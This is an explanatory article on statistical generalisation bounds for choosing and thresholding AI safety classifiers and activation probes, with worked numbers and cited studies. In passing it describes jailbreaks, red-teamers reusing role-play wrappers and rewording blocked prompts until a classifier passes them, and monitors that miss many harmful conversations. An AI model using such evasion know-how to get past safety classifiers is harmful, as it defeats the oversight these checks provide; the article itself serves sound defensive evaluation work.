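# Generalisation bounds for selecting safety classifiers under label noise and non-i.i.d. red-team sampling

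## The selection problem and the error to be minimised

Generalisation bounds are theorems of statistical learning theory that limit how far a classifier's error on new examples can exceed its error on the examples used to choose it. They matter for safety classifiers, which label a prompt, response or whole conversation as harmful or harmless, because developers choose these classifiers by measured error and then rely on them for new inputs.

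A safety classifier runs alongside a large language model. When the classifier flags a request or an answer, the system blocks it, passes it to a less capable model or sends it on for a closer check. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a typical case. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic returned its language model Claude Fable 5 to service with a new classifier, aimed at a jailbreak (a way of wording prompts that gets round a model's safeguards) that researchers at Amazon had found. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

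Developers train and test such classifiers largely on red-team data, the labelled prompts and conversations produced when people or other language models attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers tried to extract information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A test made only of attacks would favour a classifier that flags everything, so developers add harmless examples, some from ordinary traffic and some that resemble attacks.

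Few developers train just one classifier. Many now use probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, because they cost almost nothing to run. Each new language model needs its own probe, with new labels and a new choice of architecture. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) points out that developers learn how well a probe will work only by training and comparing many configurations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini models. The team compared more than ten probe designs, trained each from 100 random starting points (seeds), and set a threshold, the score above which a probe flags a prompt. They left very long prompts out of the training data for most designs because including them raised the training cost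 22-fold. An automated search generated and scored roughly 2,500 further architectures. The team chose the seeds and thresholds with the lowest error on validation data. When choosing a design, they also considered how uncertain the measured error was, and selected a probe with a test error of 2.64% over a variant at 2.50% whose error bars were far wider.

### Risk and its three parts

Write X for an input and Y for its correct label under the developer's policy, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The population P is a probability distribution over pairs (X, Y): it fixes how often each kind of input turns up and how likely each is to be harmful. A loss function puts a price on mistakes. Under 0–1 loss, the simplest, a mistake costs 1 and a correct answer costs nothing. The risk of a classifier f is its expected loss on the population, which under 0–1 loss is its error rate:

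R(f) = P( f(X) ≠ Y ).

Nobody can compute R(f), because nobody knows P. The developer has n labelled examples, and can compute the average loss on those, the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (number of the n examples on which f is wrong) / n.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the classifier with the lowest R̂. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) defines ERM for any loss as minimising the average loss over the sample, which stands in for the unknown population. Picking the candidate with the fewest validation errors is ERM over a short list. Fitting the weights of a probe is roughly ERM over an infinite family, though training usually minimises a smooth substitute for the error count, such as cross-entropy.

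The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample may not have the lowest true error rate. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% makes about 500 mistakes on 10,000 independent examples, with a standard deviation of about 22. A rival with a true rate of 5.2% makes about 520. If the two err independently of each other, the worse one makes fewer mistakes on the sample roughly one time in four.

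The most demanding standard for judging a selected classifier is the Bayes classifier. It flags input x when η(x), the probability that x is harmful, exceeds one half, and no rule has a lower error rate. It still makes mistakes, because the text of a request does not always determine its label. Anthropic gives the example of exploit development and penetration testing, which both attackers and authorised security professionals do; whether the work is legitimate depends on who does it and under what authorisation. If 30% of the people who send a certain request mean harm, the best rule based only on the text lets it through and is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes risk is the average of such unavoidable errors, E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))].

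Now let f* be the Bayes classifier, f° the best classifier in the family under consideration, and f̂ the one the developer chose. The risk of the chosen classifier splits exactly:

R(f̂) = R(f*) + [R(f°) − R(f*)] + [R(f̂) − R(f°)].

Suppose the Bayes risk is 2%, the best candidate has an error rate of 5%, and the developer picks one with 5.6%. Then 2 points are unavoidable, 3 are the family's own shortfall and 0.6 come from selection. That last term is the excess risk, which van der Laan also calls regret, and it is the only one that the bounds for selection control. (Some textbooks measure excess risk from the Bayes classifier instead, so a reader of a claimed guarantee has to check the baseline.)

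A small excess risk is therefore compatible with a bad classifier. If every candidate misses 40% of attacks, so will the one chosen by a perfect selection procedure. In the work of Kramár and colleagues, the family's shortfall was by far the larger problem. Going from the simplest linear probe to the best architecture cut their weighted test error from 0.064 to 0.025, while using validation data to choose the best seed instead of a middling one typically cut it by 0.003. A richer family reduces the shortfall but makes ERM more likely to choose a classifier that does well on the sample by chance, and much of learning theory concerns this tradeoff. Fresh test data can estimate the total R(f̂) but not how it divides into its parts.

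### Fixing the target before using the data

None of these quantities is defined until the developer specifies the population, unit, policy and loss. The developer needs to do this before comparing candidates, because choosing the target after comparing 100 candidates on several possible targets is a second selection on the same data, and a bound that covers only the choice among the 100 candidates does not account for it.

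The population should be the inputs the classifier will receive in use. In practice, developers often use a public dataset as a substitute. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds on WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and a chatbot, so their refusal rate is primarily an estimate for WildChat conversations.

The unit can be a prompt, a turn or a conversation, and the choice changes the labels. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven language models and collected 41,944 prompt–response pairs. The prompt and response labels agreed for only 50.46% of the pairs. Most of the gap came from models that answered malicious prompts safely, as 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. Some of the gap arose because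 "malicious" in two of the four source datasets meant an attempt to hijack the model's instructions, not a harmful request as such. A classifier that does well on one set of labels can therefore do badly on the other. Cunningham and colleagues had a related difficulty. Their labels apply to whole exchanges, but their classifier has to decide while the answer is still being written, and a harmless opening may belong to an exchange that turns harmful later.

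The correct label for a request depends on the policy that defines harm, so a question about a lab result can need a new label when the policy changes, even if its wording stays the same. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It also keeps an adjustable "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that at first blocked almost every biology question. The company then rewrote the rules for what is in scope, built new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. That drop reflects changes to both the policy and the classifier, and an error rate computed under the old rules could not have predicted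 it.

### Weighted errors

Ordinary risk already contains a judgement about missed harm and false alarms. Let π be the share of inputs that are harmful, FNR the share of harmful inputs that the classifier misses, and FPR the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Then, as Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, write it out,

R(f) = π × FNR + (1 − π) × FPR.

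When harmful inputs are rare, missed attacks barely affect this target. If one input in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything has an error rate of 0.1%.

The usual fix is to give the two errors different weights, c₁ for a missed harm and c₀ for a false alarm. The best possible rule then flags an input when η(x) exceeds c₀/(c₀ + c₁) instead of one half. If a missed harm has 99 times the weight of a false alarm, the rule flags any input with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Bounds for 0–1 loss carry over to fixed weights, with the range of the loss changed from 1 to the larger weight.

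Kramár and colleagues put their weights on error rates. They set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates over the validation datasets, with these weights:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary traffic | 50 |
| Missed attacks | 5 |
| False alarms on hard benign cases | 2 |

A hard benign case is a harmless prompt that looks like an attack, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened. The team wanted the probe to almost never flag everyday prompts but could accept an occasional flag on a hard case. They included hard benign cases in the training and test data but not in the validation data, so the weight of 2 affects the reported test score but not the choice of threshold.

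Weighting the false-alarm rate at 50 and the miss rate at 5 does not by itself imply indifference to attacks, because the weights apply to rates rather than individual mistakes. Converting them to weights per mistake requires π, the share of requests that are attacks. If one request in a thousand were an attack, a missed attack would count as much as about 100 false alarms (0.1 × 999). If one in ten were, a missed attack would count slightly less than a single false alarm.

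The choice of weights also determines which classifier ranks first. In an earlier version, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1, found that this led to very high miss rates, and raised it to 5. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier, has the lowest test error of the classifiers that work alone (a probe that passes its uncertain cases to Flash does better). With a weight of 1, Flash ranks eighth, even though it makes the same mistakes because it has no threshold to adjust. The weight of 1 also put a standard attention probe in third place, although that probe missed 92% of attacks hidden in long prompts. The team reports both sets of results, so readers can see how much the ranking depends on the weights.

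### A cap on one error

The alternative is to promise a limit on one error and minimise the other. Neyman–Pearson classification, named after the theory of hypothesis testing it borrows from, asks for the classifier that solves

minimise FNR subject to FPR ≤ α,

where the developer sets α in advance. Cunningham and colleagues work in this spirit: they set most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations and then compare how many attacks get through. A refusal rate is not quite a false-alarm rate, since WildChat may contain some harmful requests. The advantage of such a target is that π drops out. *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2024) accordingly treats the problem as one with two separate populations, one for each error.

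In the ideal case, the cap and the weighted sum lead to the same kind of rule. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule under a cap flags x when x is more than k times as common among harmful inputs as among harmless ones, with k set so that the false-alarm rate equals the cap. This is equivalent to flagging x when η(x) exceeds a threshold. The best rule for the weighted sum has the same form, but the weights set the threshold.

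The two behave differently with finite data. Suppose the cap is 0.1%. Candidate A has a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.1% and misses 5% of attacks, while candidate B has a rate of 0.05% and misses 40%. A is the right choice. But a developer who insists on 95% confidence that the cap holds will nearly always have to take B, however many prompts are available, because no sample can distinguish a rate of exactly 0.1% from one just above it. Rigollet and Tong prove a version of this for mixtures of two classifiers. In some cases, any rule strictly below the cap α misses at least α more harm than the best rule that meets the cap, whatever the sample size.

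They replace the error count with a convex loss, a smoother function that is never smaller than the count, and tighten the cap on the sample by a margin that shrinks as the number of benign examples grows. The guarantee is sound but requires a lot of data. For weighted votes among 100 classifiers at 95% confidence, with the theorem's own constants and the hinge loss (a standard convex choice), the margin is about 16.3 divided by the square root of the number of benign examples. With a cap of 0.1%, the tightened limit rises above zero only after about 265 million benign prompts. Certifying a single classifier fixed beforehand, at the same cap and confidence, takes 2,995 independent benign prompts without a false alarm. Earlier work instead tolerated a small overshoot of the cap.

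If harmful and harmless requests overlap heavily, no classifier that must decide every case can keep both error rates within strict limits, as Rava and Gang (2026) observe in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*. Their method lets the classifier leave uncertain cases undecided and limits both error rates among the cases it does decide. A safety classifier would have to pass the undecided cases to a larger model, a human reviewer or some other decision-maker, whose errors the limits do not cover.

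Kramár and colleagues also tried hard cut-offs on false alarms, but gave them up because they caused jumps in the score that made it confusing to work with. A weighted sum avoids these jumps, but it sets no limit on missed attacks, so a large enough improvement on ordinary traffic can offset almost any number of them, as the attention probe's third place showed.

### What the standard bounds assume

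The basic theorems assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), each a separate draw from one fixed population, and they measure risk on that same population with the correct labels. With red-team data, ordinary practice can break all three assumptions: independent draws, a single fixed population and correct labels.

Labels can be wrong. A red-teamer who sets out to write an attack may ask about a vulnerability patched years ago and record the prompt as harmful, even though the policy counts historical questions as benign. Careful annotators also disagree. Two people labelled the same 1,050 prompt–response pairs for Mishra and colleagues; one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. They disagreed on 78 pairs, so at least one of them mislabelled each of those pairs under the policy.

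The assumption that the draws are independent fails when a red-teamer finds a role-play story that gets past the classifier and uses it as a wrapper for fifty different requests. A classifier that learns to recognise the story gets all fifty right, and one that does not may get all fifty wrong. Wu and Wei built their jailbreak dataset from 261 such wrappers and up to a million examples, or about 3,800 examples per wrapper at full size. Independence also fails when a red-teamer rewords a blocked prompt until it passes, because each new prompt depends on how the classifier treated the last.

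Paid testers seeking weapons information write differently from the public, so sampling their prompts violates the assumption that the sample comes from the population whose traffic the classifier will screen. Samples of harmless traffic can also differ from deployment traffic. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The lower refusal rates favoured the developer, but the calibration did not guarantee them.

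### A case with numbers

A developer with 10,000 labelled prompts might want to select the classifier with the lowest error rate under 0–1 loss and guarantee a limit on that error rate at 95% confidence. Confidence refers to the procedure, so if the developer repeated it with new samples, the stated limit would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The developer might choose from a shortlist of 100 finished classifiers, such as ten seeds of each of five architectures on two training mixes, all trained on other data with their thresholds already set. Or the developer might use the 10,000 prompts to fit a linear probe on 50 features. Such a probe takes a weighted sum of 50 numbers from the language model's activations, adds a constant and flags the prompt if the total is positive. The weights can take any value, so this family is infinite, and the number of candidates no longer measures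 how easily one of them could fit the sample by chance.

The prompts came in 200 groups of 50, and one red-teamer wrote each group starting from one template. The developer has 10,000 independent observations if prompts within a group are no more alike than prompts from different groups, but only 200 if the classifiers treat all 50 prompts in a group the same way.

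## Choosing from a shortlist with held-out data

The developer with 100 finished classifiers has the simplest selection problem in learning theory, because the list of candidates is finite and the 10,000 labelled prompts were held out of training. The calculations below assume that the prompts are drawn independently from a single population and labelled correctly.

### From one classifier to a hundred

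Take a single classifier f that the developer fixed before looking at the data. On each prompt its loss is 1 or 0, so its errors behave like heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R(f). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of heads can stray from that probability. The proof starts from Markov's inequality: the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches c is at most its mean divided by c. Applied to an exponential, with any positive number s, this gives

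P( R(f) − R̂(f) ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−snε) × E[ e^(sn(R(f) − R̂(f))) ].

Because the prompts are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of n factors, one for each prompt. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8), because a loss lies between 0 and 1. Setting s = 4ε makes the whole expression smallest and leaves

P( R(f) − R̂(f) ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so the chance of a gap of at least ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, ε is 0.0136. The proof uses independence only to write the expectation as a product, and that step fails when prompts are related.

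Using the held-out data to select f violates a different condition, that the developer fixed f before seeing those data. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer after each has taken one trial shot. If there are enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck.

The remedy is to make the guarantee hold for all the candidates at once. The chance that at least one of K events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the chance that any of the K measured error rates is off by ε or more is at most 2Ke^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the permitted failure probability, and solving for ε gives

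ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ).

For K = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is √(ln(4,000)/20,000) ≈ 0.020. It holds even if the candidates' errors are dependent on one another.

Three inequalities turn it into a bound on excess risk. The chosen classifier's true error is at most ε above its measured error. Its measured error is no higher than that of f°, the best candidate, because the developer picked the lowest. And the measured error of f° is at most ε above its true error. Together,

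R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε ≤ R̂(f°) + ε ≤ R(f°) + 2ε.

The factor of two arises because the held-out data may underestimate the chosen classifier's error and overestimate the best one's. In the running example, the excess risk is at most 0.041 with 95% confidence, so if the best candidate has an error rate of 5%, the chosen one has at most 9.1%.

That guarantee is weak, and adding prompts improves it only slowly. Halving the bound takes four times as many prompts, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 166,000. Adding candidates loosens the bound only slightly because K enters only through its logarithm, which van der Laan notes is a general feature of union bounds. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 raises the bound from 0.041 to 0.051.

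How tight the union bound is depends on how much the candidates differ. In his *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) constructs a problem in which the classifiers err independently and the union bound, combined with exact binomial limits, is almost exact. At a nominal failure rate of 5%, it fails at least 4.75% of the time. If all the classifiers were copies of one another, the bound for a single classifier would be enough. Ten seeds of one probe architecture presumably fall somewhere in between, but the union bound still counts them as ten separate candidates.

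### When errors are rare

Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, an error rate of one half, where the count of errors varies most. The variance of a single 0–1 loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0475 at p = 0.05. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance. For K candidates, each measured rate is within

√( 2p(1 − p) ln(2K/δ) / n ) + ln(2K/δ) / (3n)

of its true rate p. For a candidate with a 5% error rate in the running example this comes to 0.009, less than half of Hoeffding's 0.020.

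The developer does not know p, and so does not know the true variance. The empirical Bernstein bounds that Maurer and Pontil (2009) sharpened in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* use the sample variance instead, but have a larger second term. They are most useful for weighted or graded losses. For plain error counts, an exact upper limit is better, because the count has an exactly binomial distribution. This limit is the largest error rate at which the probability of the observed number of errors or fewer is at least δ. For a choice among K candidates, δ/K replaces δ.

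The gap between the methods widens as errors become rarer. These are the 95% upper limits on the true error rate of a classifier chosen from 100, using 10,000 prompts and one-sided bounds:

| Errors observed | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.95% | 5.76% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 1.37% |
| 0 | 1.95% | 0.08% |

The rare error is usually a false alarm. The earlier figure of about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms, for a cap of 0.1%, comes from the exact limit. A single classifier, fixed beforehand, with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag none of them with probability 0.999^3,000, or 5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 2.2% from the same data. One false alarm among the 3,000 would raise the exact limit to 0.16%. If the developer had used these same prompts to pick the classifier from 100 candidates, the limit with no false alarms would be 0.25%, and lowering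 it to 0.1% would take about 7,600 benign prompts, again with no false alarms.

Langford warns against the common practice of reporting the measured error rate plus or minus two standard errors. If a classifier makes no errors on a test of 3,000 prompts, that interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the classifier's true error rate is certain to be zero.

A developer can also avoid the correction for comparing 100 candidates by splitting the data, choosing a classifier on 5,000 prompts and testing only that one on the other 5,000. If it makes 250 errors in the test, the exact upper limit on its error rate is 5.5%, slightly better than the 5.76% above. The choice is noisier, however, because it uses only half the data. Held-out prompts also can't be used for training, which Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*,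 give as a reason to look for guarantees that need no held-out set when labelled safety data are scarce.

### Choosing a threshold

A developer may also have to set the threshold on a classifier's score. If the developer fixed the score itself beforehand, choosing the threshold barely loosens the generalisation bound. This holds even though there are infinitely many possible thresholds, which appears to make the union bound useless.

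The reason is that neighbouring thresholds make nearly the same mistakes. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.71 changes the decision only for prompts that score between the two. The false-alarm rate at threshold t is the share of benign prompts scoring above t, so estimating it at every t amounts to estimating one cumulative distribution. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality does this. With m benign prompts and probability at least 1 − δ, the measured false-alarm rate is within

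√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

of the true rate at all thresholds simultaneously. This is exactly the margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one threshold fixed in advance. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a version in 1956, and Massart found the best constant in 1990.

The same reasoning applies to missed harm, with harmful prompts in place of benign ones. Suppose half of the 10,000 prompts are harmful, and the developer has 100 fixed scores with no thresholds set. A union bound over the 100 scores and two kinds of error puts every measured false-alarm rate and miss rate within 3.0 percentage points of its true value, whatever thresholds the developer then picks. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same 3.0 points if the developer sets one threshold per score beforehand.

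*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses the inequality to set the threshold of an unsafe-text detector. If the threshold flags a share q of the safe calibration examples, the true false-alarm rate is at most q plus the margin. The paper adds that this does not bound the rate of missed harm, since doing so requires harmful examples.

The DKW margin is too coarse for strict caps on the false-alarm rate. With 10,000 benign prompts, the one-sided margin at 95% confidence is 1.2 percentage points, more than ten times a cap of 0.1%. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) gives a local version that is tighter for rates near 0 or 1. With the same number of prompts and the same confidence, it implies that the measured rate is at most 0.23 points below the true rate, simultaneously for all thresholds whose true rate is at most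 1%.

### Certifying a required error rate

Often the developer starts from a requirement, such as at most 1% false alarms, and wants the threshold that catches the most attacks while meeting it. *Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), treats this as a series of hypothesis tests:

1. Fix a finite grid of thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each threshold, take as the null hypothesis that its true error rate exceeds the requirement α.
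3. Compute a p-value. For error counts, it is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly α.
4. Reject null hypotheses by a procedure that keeps the chance of even one false rejection below δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that survives meets the requirement. The developer may pick any of them, even using the same data, because the guarantee covers the whole set. If none survives, the method returns no threshold.

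Step 4 leaves a choice. The Bonferroni correction, which is the union bound again, tests each of N thresholds at level δ/N. Fixed-sequence testing starts from the threshold most likely to pass, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. It suits false alarms, because their rate can only rise as the threshold comes down. With 3,000 benign prompts, a requirement of 1% and a grid of 100 thresholds, the methods differ considerably in how many false alarms they tolerate:

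| Method | Most false alarms allowed in 3,000 |
|---|---|
| DKW margin, 95% confidence | none low enough |
| Learn then test, Bonferroni | 13 |
| Learn then test, fixed sequence | 20 |
| Conformal risk control | 29 |

Conformal risk control is more permissive because it only keeps the true rate below 1% on average over calibration samples. With a continuous score, the true rate will exceed 1% in nearly half of those samples. Someone who has to vouch for a particular deployed classifier will usually want the 95% version.

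Fixed-sequence testing is fragile when the error rate can both rise and fall as the threshold is loosened. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which certifies when medical language models may answer a question, controls the error rate among answered questions, which can go up or down as the system answers more. One wrong answer among the few highest-scoring questions can end the sequence with nothing certified, even though thresholds that allow more answers would have passed. The share of a safety classifier's flags that are mistaken can also go up or down as it flags more.

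The order of testing must not depend on the data used for the tests, so *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) splits its calibration data. The paper's system sends some inputs from a low-compute safety probe to a larger model. The method uses 30% of the calibration data to discard poor thresholds from a grid of 100, and the other 70% to test the rest. In the main experiments it certifies the share of inputs sent to the larger model, so the guarantee limits compute, and safety performance has to be measured separately. The method can certify accuracy instead, but then it may find no threshold that passes.

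A monitor can also have a valid certificate and still detect harm poorly. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrated monitors that check a conversation turn by turn and raise an alarm when a safety score crosses a threshold. On red-team conversations collected by Anthropic and scored by the safety classifier Llama Guard, false alarms stayed within the set limits, but the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations even at the loosest limits. On another dataset, with a classifier trained for that task, they caught nearly all of them. Calibration controls the error it targets, here false alarms, while the quality of the safety score determines how many harmful conversations the monitors miss.

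### The best of 100 seeds

For the Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues, choosing the best of 100 seeds by validation loss (the weighted error on the validation data) instead of the median seed gave the median gain of 0.003 across designs mentioned earlier. The mean gain in test loss was 0.008, mostly because of two designs whose results varied greatly between seeds and which gained 0.031 and 0.023. In one design, the chosen seed did slightly worse on the test than the median seed. Even the mean gain is small compared with the difference between the linear baseline and the best architecture (0.064 against 0.025).

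The data were not sufficient to rank the top architectures. The team resampled its seeds many times, repeated the selection each time, and counted how often one design beat another on the test set. The selected probe beat the design found by automated search 51% of the time and the variant with slightly lower test error 48% of the time. It beat the linear baselines every time. The resampling kept the test prompts fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from a finite test set. The team concluded that finding a single best design would take more seeds or a larger evaluation set.

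The bound for a shortlist does not strictly apply to these test losses, because the validation and test prompts came from different populations. The team made them different to avoid tuning the thresholds to the test distribution. The ordinary benign prompts were all coding prompts in the test data, but had nothing to do with coding in the validation data. The test data also included long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, which the validation data lacked. The inequalities above compare candidates only on the population that supplied the validation prompts, so a seed that is nearly the best on that population may not be nearly the best on the test population.

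The simple bound would have been loose even on the validation population. The team had 8,283 benign prompts and 483 attacks for validation. The DKW inequality and the union bound limit the excess weighted error to 0.060 at 95% confidence, given those sample sizes, the weights of 50 and 5, and a free choice of threshold for each of 100 seeds. That is nearly the entire test loss of the linear baseline. A bound that used the rarity of false alarms would be tighter, but with 483 attacks, each miss rate would still be uncertain by several percentage points.

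## Choosing from a continuous family: covering numbers and VC dimension

For the linear probes on 50 features, the number of candidates K is infinite, so the union bound is infinite too. But most of these probes are nearly identical to one another, and a developer who could count only the noticeably different ones would get a finite bound again.

### Counting balls instead of classifiers

Given a distance between classifiers and a radius ε, the covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain the whole family. Its logarithm is the metric entropy. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, define entropy using a closely related number, the size of the largest set of classifiers that all lie more than ε apart. Balls of radius ε around the classifiers in such a set cover the family, because any classifier outside them could be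 added to make a larger set.

For a family indexed by k numbers, a comparison of volumes gives the count. Suppose the parameters lie in a ball of radius B, and place as many points in it as possible, all more than ε apart. The balls of radius ε/2 around these points do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius B + ε/2. Volume grows as the k-th power of the radius, so the number N of points satisfies

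N × (ε/2)^k ≤ (B + ε/2)^k, and hence N ≤ (1 + 2B/ε)^k.

The metric entropy is at most k ln(1 + 2B/ε), which grows as k ln(1/ε) when ε shrinks.

Now take a loss between 0 and 1 that changes by at most ε, on every input, when the parameters move by ε. The union bound covers the centres of the balls. Every other probe lies within ε of a centre, so its true risk and its empirical risk each differ from the centre's by at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every probe in the family satisfies

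|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ 2ε + √( (k ln(1 + 2B/ε) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

In the running example, k is 51, counting the constant, and n is 10,000. With B = 1, a radius of about 0.005 minimises the right-hand side. The entropy is then at most 306, and the gap between true and empirical risk is at most 0.134. The excess risk is at most twice that, 0.27, compared with 0.041 for the shortlist of 100. Making the ball ten times as wide raises the bound on the gap only to 0.156, because the entropy bound grows logarithmically with B, whereas it grows linearly with k.

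### From one radius to all of them

Using a single radius is wasteful, because it treats probes in neighbouring balls as if they had nothing in common. Chaining approximates each probe by a centre at a coarse radius, then by one at half that radius, and so on. There are more possible steps at finer radii, but each step changes the loss less. A step of length 2⁻ʲ changes an average over n examples by a random amount of order 2⁻ʲ/√n, so a union bound over all steps of that length contributes about 2⁻ʲ √(ln N(2⁻ʲ)/n). Adding up the contributions gives Dudley's entropy integral,

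(C/√n) × ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε,

where ε runs from zero to the largest distance within the family and C is a constant.

For a family with k parameters, Dudley's integral is finite and gives a bound of order √(k/n). The single-radius bound has order √(k ln n/n), because the best radius shrinks as the sample grows. Despite its better rate, Dudley's bound is vacuous at the sample size in the example above: it is about 0.096 without the constant C, but exceeds 1 with the common textbook value of 12. For very rich families the integral diverges. One example, from van der Laan, is functions of d variables with smoothness s when d is greater than 2s. The usual fix is to start the integral slightly above zero.

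### Close weights, different decisions

The covering argument needs a loss that changes gradually with the parameters, but 0–1 loss can change abruptly. Suppose 30% of prompts come from one template and all score within 0.001 of the threshold. A tiny change in the weights can then flip the decision on all of them, changing the error rate by up to 30 percentage points. Even with a fine grid of weights, a probe may therefore behave quite differently from the nearest grid point.

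One remedy is to assume that few inputs lie near the boundary. We scale each probe's weights to length 1, which leaves its decisions unchanged, and scale the inputs so that moving the weights by ε moves every score by at most ε. We then assume that, for every probe, at most a share Ct of inputs scores within t of zero. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, discuss a "soft-margin" condition of this kind for the best linear classifier alone. The covering argument needs the condition to hold for every probe in the family, so a developer cannot check it from the scores of one trained probe.

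Under this condition, brackets are the right objects to count. A bracket consists of a lower function, an upper function and every classifier between them. Its size is the average gap between the two functions, and bracketing entropy is the logarithm of the smallest number of brackets of size at most ε that cover the family. For a probe at the centre of a ball, let the lower function flag inputs that the probe scores above ε and the upper function flag those it scores above −ε. Every probe in the ball lies between these functions, which disagree on at most a fraction Cε of inputs. The bracketing entropy therefore also grows as k ln(1/ε), with C inside the logarithm.

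Brackets also control error on the sample, which ordinary balls may not, because two classifiers can agree on nearly the whole population and still disagree on many of the sampled prompts. The two ends of a bracket are fixed functions, so the union bound applies to them, and they limit the sample error of everything between them.

### VC dimension

Bounds based on VC dimension need no condition on the boundary, because they depend on the patterns of decisions a family can produce, not on distances between parameters. Even an infinite family of probes can flag 10,000 given prompts in only finitely many ways. A family shatters a set of prompts if it can produce every possible pattern of flags on them, and its VC dimension V is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

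A linear probe on two features flags the points on one side of a line. If three points form a triangle, the probe can flag any subset of them, but it cannot shatter four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates the outer three from the inner one. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the diagonals cross. So V is 3 with two features. In general, V for affine probes (linear probes with a constant term) is the number of features plus one, so 50 features give V = 51.

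Once the sample size n exceeds V, the number of patterns grows only polynomially in n and is at most (en/V)^V, by Sauer's lemma. With V = 51 and n = 10,000, the natural logarithm of this bound is 320, compared with 6,931 for all 2^10,000 conceivable patterns. The corresponding logarithm for the shortlist was ln 100, or 4.6.

Massart and Nédélec give bounds for the case where the Bayes classifier belongs to the family, so excess risk is the same whether measured from the Bayes classifier or from the best classifier in the family. For any such distribution, the expected excess risk of ERM is at most a constant times √(V/n). No other method can guarantee more than a constant-factor improvement, provided that V is between 2 and n. Early versions of the upper bound had an extra logarithmic factor, which chaining removes. *Structure-aware error bounds for linear classification with the zero-one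 loss* (Kabán and Durrant, 2017) uses a high-probability version that replaces V with V + log(1/δ). For V = 51 and 95% confidence, this sum is about 54.

Without constants, √(V/n) is 0.071 for the running example. A probe on 4,096 raw activations has V = 4,097, which gives 0.64 on the same sample, worse than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss. For a language model with billions of parameters, V is far too large to give a useful bound, and the bounds that do work depend on how short a description of the model can be.

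The lower bound comes from a population in which the probability of harm is close to 50%. Suppose there are 51 equally common kinds of prompt that the family can shatter, and each kind is harmful with probability 53.6% or 46.4%, but the developer doesn't know which. The developer sees about 196 examples of each kind, and the share labelled harmful has a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. The best rule is a majority vote within each kind, which picks the wrong label for about one kind in six. Each such mistake raises the error rate on that kind by 7.1 percentage points, so the expected excess risk is about 0.011. Rates faster than √(V/n) are possible when no input's probability of harm is so close to 50%.

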